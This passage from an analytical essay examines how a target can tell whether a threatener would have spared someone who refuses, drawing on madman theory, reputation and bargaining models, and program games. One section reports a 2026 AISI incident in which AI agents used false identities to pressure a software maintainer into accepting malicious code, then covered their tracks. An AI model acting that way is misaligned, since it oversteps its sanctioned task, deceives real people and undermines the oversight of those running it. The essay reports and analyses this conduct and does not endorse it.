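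This makes anger look hard to fake, but deep acting is a way around that. *When Expressions of Fake Emotions Elicit Negative Reactions* (Hideg and van Kleef, 2017) distinguishes deep acting, in which a person changes what they feel and the display follows, from surface acting, in which they change only the display. Research suggests that people can reliably spot surface acting, but deep acting produces a genuine display, so there is nothing to spot. A person who uses deep acting is like a threatener that really binds itself because it expects to benefit from doing so. None of these protections apply when the threat comes in writing or from a machine.

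Unpredictability can also win concessions. The Program on Negotiation's *Emotion in Negotiations* summarises research in which people conceded more to counterparts whose emotions kept changing than to consistently angry ones, because they felt they had lost control of the negotiation. It is unclear whether faking the changes in emotion would have the same effect.

All these experiments concern whether a threatener will follow through. They don't show whether it would have threatened someone it expected to refuse. A man who flies into a rage when refused may still have chosen a victim he expected to give in.

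### Madness as a strategy

The same gap appears in the study of irrationality in international politics. Daniel Ellsberg, an economist who studied nuclear strategy early in the Cold War, gave a series of public lectures on coercion in 1959. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the lecture of 10 March, describes a game in which a victim chooses to resist or comply, and a threatener then chooses to accept this or punish. Threats tend to be implausible because punishing the victim would leave the threatener worse off. Ellsberg listed four ways to make them more plausible: the threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. He added that a threatener might really be irrational, as Hitler was. Another lecture in the series, later that month, was titled "The Political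 Uses of Madness".

This became known as the Madman Theory, and Richard Nixon adopted it as president. A leader who chooses to look mad because he expects it to frighten his opponents is about as responsive as a threatener can be.

In *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), the political scientist Roseanne McManus asks what kind of madness a leader who wants to seem mad should show. She distinguishes leaders who pursue extreme preferences rationally from leaders who don't decide by weighing consequences at all. Either kind can make a threat believable even when carrying it out would hurt him. But a leader with extreme preferences may still avoid opponents he expects to stand firm, so a reputation for refusing to give in could protect a country from him. That reputation would give less protection from a leader who doesn't weigh consequences.

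In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus (2019) tested whether leaders benefit from being seen as mad. She measured their reputations from news reports and compared them with records of military disputes. She later found that she had miscoded a variable for relative military power, and published new results in a correction (McManus, 2020). These cover 62,384 observations of pairs of leaders, and 759 disputes in which one state had threatened or used force against another.

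Leaders with reputations for madness were more likely to have disputes started against them, and strong reputations increased the risk most. When a leader with a strong reputation started a dispute, the target was more likely than usual to respond militarily. A slight reputation made the target less likely to respond, but only if the leader's country held less than about 40% of the two countries' combined military capabilities.

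The finding that madness fails to deter is the firmer of the two, because it held up when McManus changed the sample and the measure. The finding about how targets respond to a strong reputation rests on few cases, since leaders with such reputations started only about 14 of the 759 disputes (1.9%). The effect also disappeared when she averaged reputations over five or ten years.

Leaders with strong reputations for madness were less likely than others to respond militarily when challenged. This would be odd if they ignored consequences, although their challengers may have picked moments when they expected no response. The result reverses if only the most extreme reputations count as strong, so it is weak evidence.

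McManus thinks that madness fails because of a commitment problem. A mad leader's threats are believable, but his promises are not, and a target that expects to suffer anyway has less reason to give in. McManus (2025) says in the summary of a talk that this is worst when the reputation is very strong. The earlier rule, to pay when the chance c of harm after a refusal is above P/H, captures the argument once it includes d, the chance of harm after a concession. The target should then concede only if

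c − d > P/H.

If a sane threatener carries out its threat half the time when the target refuses, and never when the target concedes, then c − d is 0.5 and the target in the running example concedes. A threatener that seems mad might raise c to 0.95, but if it also raises d to 0.9, the difference is only 0.05 and the target refuses. A weak country with a slightly mad leader may do better, because the leader's madness can raise c while the country's weakness keeps d low.

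Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, finds somewhat more support for the madman theory. In five survey experiments, perceived madness gave leaders limited advantages against foreign adversaries but did them significant harm at home. A leader who depends on public support therefore has more reason not to feign madness than it might seem, which makes apparent madness slightly better evidence of real madness.

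### Fault or calculation in an AI agent

When the threatener is a machine, the target also has to consider that it may be malfunctioning. The target can ask for proof that a concession would work, for example by having the threatener restore one file before any payment. A responsive threatener and a blind committer can usually both pass this test, but a system that has lost the ability to stop cannot. The target can also watch how the system deals with obstacles, because a simple fault repeats the same behaviour whatever gets in its way.

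In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered a case that shows the limits of this second test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which AI agents tried to solve a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and some safety filters switched off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, and 17 of these came from Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

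AISI describes deception and pressure, not a demand backed by harm, so this wasn't a threat in the sense used here, but it shows several of the signs that neither a blind committer nor a simple fault would produce. The agent researched the project's maintainers before approaching them. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

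There was still a fault in a number of runs, where a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond the rules. AISI thinks this explains the behaviour only in part, because in some runs the agent acted the same way when it had the instructions it needed. A fault can give an agent a bad goal, or hide the legitimate route to a good one, without impairing its ability to calculate. An agent with such a fault may still adapt to its target as cleverly as any blackmailer. Conceding to the agent in these runs would not have resolved the problem either, because the approval it wanted would have let the malicious code in.

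The record still doesn't show whether a predicted refusal would have kept the agent away. The agent changed its methods after the maintainer had already refused, so its behaviour depended on what the maintainer did. It may have chosen this project because it expected the maintainer to approve the code, or only because the project was useful for the exercise. AISI says that the agent kept looking for a way to succeed when its task was difficult, so a maintainer known to be strict might have led it to target somebody else, which would have protected the maintainer without making the public any safer.

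An agent's behaviour may also reflect what another agent learned. One agent left instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, and later agents found and used them. An observer who saw only a later agent might conclude that it had never studied its target, when it had inherited the earlier agent's research.

An investigator could test for responsiveness by running the exercise again with a simulated maintainer who is known to be strict. This is possible only because developers can copy and restart a model. Even with Mythos 5, most of the 43 runs went as intended, so the investigator would need many repetitions to detect a difference. The agent's beliefs about its situation would also matter. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought it was in a fictional test. If it took the maintainer for part of the exercise, it was guided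 by a forecast of how a test designer would write the character, and a real maintainer's record of refusing would have had little influence on that forecast.

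## What does a reputation for not backing down reveal?

A threatener's past conduct is often public even when its reasons are not. Even a record of carrying out its threat every time somebody refused can be weak evidence that it is a blind committer. Economists who study bargaining have found that if a few players really are *obstinate types*, which always make the same demand and never give way, calculating players can gain by behaving like them. A target therefore has reason to be careful about concluding from the record that refusing would only bring on the harm.

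The research grew out of Reinhard Selten's puzzle about a chain store with branches in several towns, which faces a possible competitor in each town in turn. The store can put up with a newcomer or start a price war, which costs it more. A price war in the first town seems sensible because it might scare off later competitors. But in the last town there is nobody left to scare off, so the store won't fight there. Competitors can work this out, so a price war in the second-to-last town wouldn't scare off the last competitor, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town, including the first.

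Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs to Selten's model. If competitors see even a small chance that the store likes fighting, a store that dislikes it still has a reason to fight early on. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result.

### Three targets in a row

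The same reasoning applies to threats. Take P = 10, H = 100 and K = 2 again, and suppose a threatener makes its demand of a different target each day from Monday to Wednesday. Each target hears what happened on the earlier days. There is a 2% chance that the threatener is obstinate and always does the harm when refused. Otherwise it is calculating and has not bound itself, so it can back down. The example is easiest to solve by working backwards from Wednesday.

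On Wednesday, a calculating threatener has no later target to impress, so it backs down if the target refuses. The target therefore pays only if it thinks the probability that the threatener is obstinate is greater than P/H, or 10%.

On Tuesday, a calculating threatener that meets a refusal does the harm about 18% of the time, spending 2 for a chance to collect 10 the next day. If it always did the harm, Wednesday's target would learn nothing from it, would still think obstinacy only 2% likely, and would refuse. If it never did the harm, anyone who did would prove they were obstinate, and imitating them would earn a profit of 8. At 18%, seeing the harm done leads Wednesday's target to believe there is a 10% chance that the threatener is obstinate, which makes the target indifferent between paying and refusing. Wednesday's target then pays one time in five, which makes the threatener indifferent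 too. Counting both types of threatener, Tuesday's target faces a 20% chance of harm if it refuses, so it pays.

If Monday's target refuses, a calculating threatener always does the harm. It loses 2 by doing so, but backing down would show everyone that it was calculating, and Tuesday's target would then refuse instead of paying 10. So Monday's target pays as well.

| Day | Belief in obstinacy before a refusal | How often a calculating threatener does the harm | Belief after the harm |
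|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2% | Always | 2% |
| Tuesday | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Wednesday | 10% | Never | 100% |

(The rows assume that each target refuses. If Tuesday's target pays, the belief on Wednesday is still 2%.)

If everyone were certain that the threatener was calculating, it would collect nothing. The 2% doubt earns it 20, and it need not harm anybody, because the first two targets pay and it backs down on Wednesday. So a threatener whose targets usually pay may have a fearsome reputation without ever having carried out a threat.

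Much less doubt is needed when more targets remain. With n targets left, including the present one, the target pays if the chance of obstinacy is above (P/H)ⁿ. With six left, one chance in a million is enough.

How strongly an act of harm indicates obstinacy depends on when it was done. Monday's harm is no evidence of obstinacy, because both types would have done it, while Wednesday's is proof, because only the obstinate type would have. A target studying a record should therefore ask how many future dealings the threatener expected when it did the harm. Harm done late in a career, or just before the threatener had to stop, is much better evidence than harm done at the start.

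This weakens one of the signs listed earlier, that the threatener has carried out a threat against a known refuser. The worked example assumed that only one responsive threatener in ten would have done so. But suppose that Monday's target is a known refuser and that leaving it alone would look like weakness to the others. A calculating threatener will then threaten it and harm it, losing 2 to gain 10 on Tuesday. The refuser's own reputation doesn't protect it, because the threatener isn't after its money. It would have been safe only if the later targets also made a practice of refusing.

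How much a threatener loses by building a reputation for not backing down depends on K. The blackmailer in the Mechanical Blackmail would need more than a thousand later payments to make publishing once worthwhile. If she has only a few more possible victims, then publishing is strong evidence that she wasn't building a reputation.

On Monday, refusing is certain to cause the harm, although the probability of obstinacy is only 2%. A tough record can therefore be all the evidence a CDT target needs and still be of little use to an FDT target.

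### How long a stubborn player has to hold out

In the chain-store model only one side has a reputation. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, let both sides seem obstinate. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, set out the model in its simplest form. Two players have to divide a dollar. Player 1 demands a share a₁ and player 2 demands a share a₂, which together exceed the whole dollar. Either player can give way at any moment and take what the other's demand leaves. Each may be obstinate, meaning it never gives way. The only harm comes from delay, because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now.

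If player j gives way now, it gets 1 − aᵢ. By waiting, it loses interest on that amount at the rate rⱼ(1 − aᵢ), where rⱼ is its discount rate. It gains if player i gives way first, because it then gets aⱼ instead of 1 − aᵢ, an improvement of a₁ + a₂ − 1. If player i gave way too quickly, player j would be sure to wait, and if player i gave way too slowly, player j would quit at once. For the contest to continue, the loss and the expected gain must balance, so player i gives way at the rate

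rⱼ(1 − aᵢ)/(a₁ + a₂ − 1).

Only calculating players ever give way, so the longer a player holds out, the more likely it seems to be obstinate. A calculating player gives in immediately once it is sure that its opponent is obstinate, so both players must become sure of each other's obstinacy at the same time. A player who starts with a weaker reputation for obstinacy would otherwise take longer to convince its opponent. It therefore gives way at the very start with some probability, and if it doesn't, its reputation jumps enough to make up the difference.

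Suppose that Ann and Ben each demand 0.6 and have discount rates of 0.05 a year. Each gives way at a rate of 0.05 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.1 a year. Ann is obstinate with probability 0.05 and Ben with probability 0.20. With no concession at the start, Ann's reputation would reach certainty after about 30 years (−ln 0.05/0.1) and Ben's after about 16 (−ln 0.20/0.1). Ann is behind, so she gives way at once with probability

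1 − 0.05/0.20 = 0.75.

This is consistent because, if Ann holds out at the start, the chance that she is obstinate rises to 0.05/0.25 = 0.20, the same as Ben's. From then on, the two reputations grow at the same rate. Each puts the chance that the other is obstinate at 33% after five years of deadlock, 54% after ten, and 100% after 16.

Ann's reputation quadruples in the first instant, then takes about 14 years to quadruple again. Ben's doesn't change in the first instant, because a calculating Ben would have held out then too. How long someone has held out is a poor measure of their obstinacy unless the observer knows when a calculating player in the same position would have given way.

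A smaller demand makes a player stronger. If Ann asked for 0.5 and people still thought her 5% likely to be obstinate, she would give way at the start with probability 0.63 instead of 0.75, because Ben would lose more by making her wait. Patience also helps. Abreu and Gul find that when obstinate types are very rare and include suitable moderate ones, the outcome depends almost entirely on patience, and each player's share equals the other's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. If one player's rate is 0.05 and the other's is 0.10, the more patient player gets two thirds. A threatener that usually wins its standoffs may therefore just be more patient than its targets.

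A target does worse when everyone knows it is calculating. Fanning and Wolitzky describe an earlier result by Roger Myerson, in which only one player might be obstinate. If both players are patient and can make offers often, the other player soon gives the possibly obstinate one almost everything it demands, even when obstinacy is very unlikely. The standoff ends too quickly for anyone to learn whether the player making the demand was obstinate or just calculating.

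Deadlines also affect what holding out shows. In a later model by Fanning, players must agree before an uncertain deadline, and agreements cluster at the beginning and near the end. Few players of either type give way in between, so a blackmailer who stays firm through the middle of a 24-hour deadline has shown very little about which type they are.

The model also implies that a player who changes its offer has revealed that it is calculating and might as well give in completely. But in early experiments where people bargained freely over a computer, small changes in their demands did not lead to immediate agreement. A target that gets a small discount therefore shouldn't expect the threatener to give in completely.

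### Do people imitate obstinate players?

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested the model by having participants bargain with either another person or an obstinate computer player committed to a fixed demand. Participants didn't know which they faced. Each announced a demand, and if the two demands were incompatible, the pair entered a contest in which each side could only hold out or give way. Fanning and Wolitzky report that people made the computer's demand more often than they did in a control version where everybody knew they faced a person.

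So people saw the advantage of passing for a machine, but their behavior fit the theory only loosely. Many still asked for an equal split, and some asked for only a third, which the experimenters took as a wish to avoid conflict. Others made aggressive demands too often, and their standoffs lasted longer than the theory predicts.

Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, studied what happens when people can walk away. The theory comes from Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel. If each player would rather leave than accept what an obstinate opponent offers, anyone who convincingly appears obstinate drives the other side away, so a calculating player gains nothing by pretending to be obstinate.

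In the main experiment, 272 students took turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrank by 10% after each round. In some sessions there were two robots for every eight students, so each student had a 25% chance of facing one. Everybody knew that the robots would insist on 70%. In some sessions either side could also leave, giving each a third of what remained, slightly more than the 30% a robot would leave them.

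| | No option to leave | Option to leave |
|---|---|---|
| With robots: students who first demanded exactly 70% | 45% | 13% |
| Without robots: students who first demanded more than two thirds | 11% | 10% |

When robots were present, the option to leave removed most of the imitation. By these figures, a student who faced an opening demand of 70% had about a 43% chance of playing against a robot if leaving was not an option, and about a 72% chance if it was. The robots behaved identically in both versions, so the demand became better evidence of a robot only because fewer people had a reason to copy it.

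This gives targets of threats a reason to have a known alternative to paying. If good backups reduce the harm below the size of the demand, the target would refuse even a threatener it knew to be obstinate, so a calculating threatener gains nothing by looking obstinate. Threateners who still press such a target are more likely to be truly obstinate.

Without robots, the option to leave had no effect on tough demands. Heggedal and colleagues think this is because players had no shared idea of how an obstinate player behaves, and so had nothing definite to imitate. They didn't measure beliefs, and their extra sessions only partly support this explanation. When they allowed only demands of 50% or 70%, which leaves just one way to be obstinate, tough demands rose by 15 percentage points in the sessions without robots, but the rise was statistically significant in only one of two tests. They also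 tried telling people after each game whether their opponent had been a robot or a person. Imitation barely changed, so people were probably not copying the robots mainly to pass as robots themselves.

If they are right, a threatener can more easily pass for a blind committer when targets already have a clear picture of one. For example, if a well-known strain of ransomware never negotiates, any other criminal can copy its behavior. Someone who refuses to back down in an unfamiliar way has to persuade each target that this kind of obstinacy exists.

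The option to leave cut the average delay from 1.6 rounds to 0.3, but it didn't save any money overall because people used it too often. Some left even when they had been offered more than a third. Heggedal and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unfair offers. A target with a good alternative may likewise resist some threats when paying would have left it better off.

How much imitation matters also depends on how many people are obstinate to begin with. Heggedal and colleagues estimate that 10% to 13% of their students were obstinate without any prompting, because they kept demanding more than two thirds when this was unprofitable. Outside the laboratory, a study of eBay's Best Offer system found that many negotiations drag on and then fail, which is hard to explain if obstinacy is very rare. Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi showed that obstinate types can survive competition with calculating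 ones if calculating puts people at even a slight disadvantage.

### When obstinate players choose what to demand

The obstinate player doesn't choose its own demand in any of these models, but it does in *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2025). It knows in advance that it won't be able to retreat, and picks its opening demand accordingly. Sanktjohanser has in mind political leaders who know better than their counterparts how much backing down would hurt them at home, such as Theresa May, who announced "red lines" for the Brexit negotiations.

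With this small change, when stubborn players are rare, almost any outcome between an efficient equal split and a ruinous delay can be an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. An observer can no longer predict how the bargaining will go from the players' patience and initial reputations, and so can't say what a given demand reveals.

In one of her examples, a tenth of players are stubborn, and both types choose whether to demand 1/3 or 4/5. Stubborn players choose the larger demand 77% of the time, and the others choose it 62% of the time. Seeing that demand therefore raises the chance that a player is stubborn from 10% to only about 12%.

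In another model, half of players are stubborn, and a tough demand means the opposite. Stubborn players ask for 1/3 and flexible ones ask for 4/5, so asking for 4/5 proves that a player can back down. Asking for a lot is riskier for stubborn players, because two of them with incompatible demands never agree and get nothing. A player who asked for 4/5 gives way at once to one who asked for 1/3. Long standoffs happen only between two flexible players, so holding out is a sign of flexibility in this model.

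It is unclear how far a target should rely on this. Many of these outcomes arise only if players treat any unexpected demand as certain proof that the other side is flexible, which is an extreme reaction. If players must always allow some chance that the other side is stubborn, the equal split is the only outcome left in which both players, stubborn or flexible, choose from the same demands. Adding even a few types that always ask for half also restores the equal split in such cases, provided stubborn players of every kind are very rare. Flexible players might also avoid the delay altogether if they could revise their offers during the standoff.

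The model to use depends on how the threatener became unable to retreat. Sanktjohanser (2022), in an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of a manager who sends an employee to deliver a demand with no room to negotiate. The employee is the kind of fixed type that Abreu and Gul assume. A threatener that takes an oath and then sets its own terms is closer to Sanktjohanser's stubborn player. If it demands nearly everything the target has, the target should wonder whether the threatener really can't back down.

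When her stubborn player chooses its demand, it considers how the other side will respond. It then sticks to that demand whatever the other side does. So even a perfect record of never retreating doesn't show that a threatener ignores how its target will respond when deciding what to threaten.

### Records of agents that can be copied, retrained or renamed

A reputation is useful only if the party that earned it is the one making the threat now. This is usually easy to check with people. But a developer can run many copies of an AI agent at once, change its behavior overnight, or rename it, and each of these affects what its record can show.

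A reputation for not backing down is more profitable for an agent with many copies. The human blackmailer needed more than a thousand later payments to justify publishing once. If a system has 5,000 copies, each waiting for an answer from a different target, publishing once is worthwhile if it persuades just over a fifth of those targets to pay. Publishing would be strong evidence of blindness in a person, but an agent with many copies might do it simply to persuade other targets to pay.

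Copies with the same weights and instructions tend to behave alike, so what one did is evidence about the rest. But ten copies that each held firm are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a blind committer is twice as likely as a responsive threatener to hold firm once. A target that treated the ten cases as independent would multiply its odds that the threatener is blind by 2^10, or 1,024. If a single operator decided once that all ten should act tough, the target should multiply those odds by only 2.

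Changing names removes the penalty for backing down. In the three-day example, a calculating threatener harms Monday's target because otherwise everyone will know on Tuesday that it is calculating. Suppose it can back down on Monday and return the next day under a new name. If Tuesday's target treats the new name as it would have treated an untested threatener, that target pays, and the threatener has saved 2 by backing down. Targets can protect themselves by refusing to pay any threatener without a history, but a calculating threatener may then do some harm early on to acquire one. An operator may even be able to fake the history by running the supposed victims itself.

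A name can also pass to somebody else. *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (Kreps, 1990) separates the identity that carries a reputation from the entity behind it, so the reputation can outlast any one holder. Suppose an operator buys the name of a truly blind agent and gives it to a calculating one. As long as the name brings in payments of 10, it is worth spending 2 now and then to defend it. The new agent will therefore carry out its threats much as the old one did. The record still predicts what follows a refusal, but it no longer shows whether the agent would have spared a target it expected to refuse.

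Retraining can break even the first of these links, because the agent's name and owner stay the same while its behaviour changes. A target might be 90% sure that an agent is obstinate and then hear that the developer has updated it. If there is a 30% chance that the update gave the agent a new disposition with only a 2% chance of being obstinate, the same as the threatener's on Monday, the target should now be about 64% sure. The 30% is hard to estimate, since a developer may announce a large update that leaves this trait alone or change the trait without telling anyone. Fanning and Wolitzky listed the effect of players gaining and losing commitment over time as an open question in the field.

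An agent may also stay stubborn through many updates only because its developer keeps whichever version collects the most money. So a target that wants to know whether refusals could have prevented a threat should keep records by owner or developer as well as by agent, and look for cases where the owner or developer withdrew or softened an agent after targets stopped paying. This works only if the target can tell who the owner is, and an owner who expects such scrutiny can hide behind new companies and payment accounts.

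## What can AI agents learn by reading each other's code?

A threatener's record shows only what it did to the targets it met. If the threatener is a program and the target has its source code, the target can also find out what the program would do to others. A single threat never reveals T(refuse), the threatener's action towards a predicted refuser, but a target with the code can often find it by running the program once.

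Game theorists study this situation through program games, which Moshe Tennenholtz set out in 2004. Each player submits a program that reads the other players' source code, and the actions the programs return decide the outcome. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate the idea with Tennenholtz's CliqueBot, which plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a different program, because the other player's CliqueBot would then defect. A pair of programs that neither player can gain by switching away from is called a program equilibrium.

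### Two threateners and two test targets

Here are two threateners, in a simplified form of the programming language Python.

```
def ALWAYS(target):
    return "threaten"

def IF_PAID(target):
    if target(IF_PAID) == "concede":
        return "threaten"
    return "abstain"
```

ALWAYS ignores its input, so it is a constant program. IF_PAID runs the target's program to see how the target would respond to a threat. Two very simple targets are enough to tell them apart.

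```
def PAYER(threatener):
    return "concede"

def REFUSER(threatener):
    return "refuse"
```

| Threatener | Against PAYER | Against REFUSER |
|---|---|---|
| ALWAYS | threaten | threaten |
| IF_PAID | threaten | abstain |

If a threatener uses no random numbers and its output varies, its action must depend on which target it faces, but it may not depend on the target's response. For example, a program that threatens only targets whose names begin with P would produce the same row as IF_PAID. A tester can make such coincidences unlikely by writing several payers and several refusers in different styles.

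Identical outputs prove much less. Consider a third threatener.

```
def MIMIC(target):
    if target == REFUSER:
        return "threaten"
    if target(MIMIC) == "concede":
        return "threaten"
    return "abstain"
```

MIMIC threatens both test targets, as ALWAYS does, but spares every refuser except the one in the test. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if a player's opponent sees only its behaviour on certain test inputs, the player can behave in any way on the others. They compare this to the worry that AI systems behave differently when they recognise a test.

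Suppose that a target uses the test to decide whether to pay.

```
def TESTER(threatener):
    if threatener(REFUSER) == "threaten":
        return "concede"
    return "refuse"
```

TESTER concedes to ALWAYS, which would have threatened it anyway. TESTER refuses IF_PAID, which runs TESTER, finds that it would refuse, and doesn't threaten it. But TESTER also concedes to MIMIC, which finds this out the same way and threatens it. MIMIC's disguise takes two lines of code. In the running example (P = 10, H = 100, K = 2), MIMIC loses only 2 from the disguise whenever it meets a target with exactly REFUSER's code.

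Anyone who read MIMIC's code would immediately recognize the imitation, so reading a program can reveal more than running it. Reading can also expose mistakes. If the author of IF_PAID had mistyped the condition so that it was always true, the program would threaten everybody, and no test run could distinguish it from ALWAYS. A reader could still tell from the code that the author meant to spare those who would refuse. Telling the author about the mistake might prevent the next threat, even though refusing could not have prevented this one.

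A target could test whether it would have been threatened even if it were going to refuse, by running the threatener's program on a copy of its own code altered to refuse. But there are many ways to alter the code, and a program like MIMIC may threaten some of the altered copies and not others.

### Why no test works for every program

Rice's theorem, a basic result in the theory of computation, implies that no general procedure can decide whether a program's output depends on its input. The theorem rules out such a procedure for every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none have.

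No procedure can always tell whether a threatener is blind, because such a procedure could also tell whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program. Given any program W, one can build a threatener that counts the characters in its target's code and runs W for that many steps. It abstains if W has finished by then and the target would refuse, and threatens otherwise. If W never finishes, the threatener threatens everyone, so it is blind. If W finishes after a million steps, the threatener spares every refuser whose code is at least a million characters long, so it is not blind.

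The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but some programs, such as ALWAYS, are easy to recognise as blind. Duclaux and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only a fixed, finite set of programs that all finish when run against each other, so in principle someone could run every pair. A target can also refuse to pay any threatener whose code it can't analyse. Anyone who builds a blind committer to collect money from such targets then has a strong reason to keep its code short and simple.

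### Programs that act on proofs

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study programs that look for mathematical proofs about each other. One is DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation"), which Duclaux and colleagues call DupocBot. Before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, it goes through every string of up to k characters, looking for a valid proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. As long as the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, no opponent can defect against DupocBot while DupocBot cooperates.

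Failing to find a proof about an opponent shows much less than finding one. Critch and colleagues also define CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD cooperates if proofs are limited to ten characters, because even this obvious fact has no proof that short. If the limit is a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

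These programs are also easy to misjudge from their descriptions. When the limit is large enough, two copies of DupocBot cooperate, although each seems to need the other to cooperate first. Two copies of CUPOD, which sounds more generous, defect against each other. Both results follow from Löb's theorem, which deals with statements about their own provability.

A target of threats could similarly concede only when it finds a proof that the threatener threatens every refuser. MIMIC would fail this test because it doesn't threaten every refuser, and a sound system can't prove a false statement. If the code is genuine, such a target never makes a false concession to a responsive program, so its f is zero. Responsive threateners who know this have no reason to threaten it.

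Its only errors are false refusals of blind committers whose blindness it can't prove within its limit. If it can prove a share s of them blind, it loses 200 − 180s a year in the running example. When s is above 5/9, or about 56%, this is less than the 100 it would lose by paying everyone. With s = 0.8 it loses 56, the same as with the better classifier earlier, but without the risk of f rising past the critical rate. However, the proof is about the program, so the target can't learn from it whether a calculating person chose to submit a constant program.

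The target could instead concede unless it found a proof that the threatener was responsive. This would be a bad rule because it would reward threateners for making their code hard to understand. A responsive threatener could make its code so complicated that the shortest proof was longer than k characters, and the target would then concede.

Even short programs can be hard to prove things about. Duclaux and colleagues describe CupodTrollBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD and cooperates unless it finds one. Against DupocBot the search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. But DupocBot will cooperate in return only if it can prove that CupodTrollBot will cooperate, which requires proving that CupodTrollBot's search fails. Nobody knows whether such a proof fits within the same search limit, because that depends on an unsolved problem in logic. A target might have the same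 trouble with a threatener that threatens whenever some search of its own fails.

### Programs that run each other

Running a program is usually simpler than proving something about it, but two programs that run each other may never finish. Forum writers contrast rocks, or *commit-rocks*, with *conditioners*, which work out what the other program would do before acting. In one of their examples, a crime boss decides whether to blackmail a mayor.

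| Crime boss | Mayor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commit-rock that always threatens | Conditioner | The mayor pays |
| Conditioner | Commit-rock that always refuses | The boss makes no threat |
| Commit-rock that always threatens | Commit-rock that always refuses | The boss carries out the threat |
| Conditioner | Conditioner | Neither program finishes |

In the last row, the boss's program runs the mayor's to see whether the mayor would pay, while the mayor's program runs the boss's to see whether the boss would threaten someone who refuses to pay. Each program waits for the other's answer, so neither reaches a decision.

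IF_PAID and TESTER are both conditioners, yet they finish running. TESTER runs the threatener against REFUSER rather than against TESTER, so the chain of simulations soon reaches a program that doesn't examine any other program. The drawback is that a threatener can recognise a fixed test, which MIMIC exploits.

The mayor's program can also avoid a loop by comparing texts instead of running the boss's program. It refuses if the boss's code exactly matches that of a known conditioner, and pays otherwise. The boss's program runs the mayor's, finds that it refuses, and makes no threat. But like CliqueBot, the mayor's program relies on exact wording, so it pays if the boss renames even one variable.

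A third remedy is for each program to answer without simulating the other a small fraction of the time. If it does so with probability 5% at every level, the chain of simulations ends after 20 levels on average.

None of these devices favours the target. A crime boss could also submit the more sophisticated program, one that recognises a conditioning mayor and threatens it anyway. Even when no programs are involved, rules that depend on each other can fail to determine a single outcome. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) gives the example of two people planning a holiday. If one will go exactly when the other goes, and the other exactly when the first stays at home, no outcome fits both rules. If each will go exactly when the other does, two outcomes fit, since they could both go or both stay at home.

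### Can language models read the code?

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes using large language models as approximate interpreters of programs. It notes that formal verification is impossible for arbitrary programs and that text-matching methods fail after trivial changes to the code. A language model can assess any program, but with no guarantee that the assessment is correct.

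*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces a benchmark called SPARC that measures how well a model can predict a program's behavior from its code. The benchmark uses 239 strategies from a public library of programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model read each strategy's code and predicted whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the strategies to get the correct answers.

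Strategies in the library have informative names and comments, so a model might answer correctly without following the code's logic. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner therefore prepared two altered versions. The masked version removed the comments and replaced the class names, and the obfuscated version also replaced all variable and function names with random strings.

| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
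|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best models lost only a few points when the names were removed, so they were mostly following the logic. Working through the code step by step helped every model that could also answer directly. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

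The models did significantly worse on strategies that use random numbers. A threatener chooses its own code, so if targets find random programs hard to read, a responsive threatener can add some randomness.

Each SPARC question is about what a program does against a single opponent. Answering it corresponds to finding T(concede) or T(refuse), not to comparing them, so SPARC doesn't test dependence. A model could get every answer right without considering whether the program would have treated a different opponent differently. To test dependence, an experimenter would have to ask what each program does against two opponents and score the model only on whether it correctly says that the actions differ.

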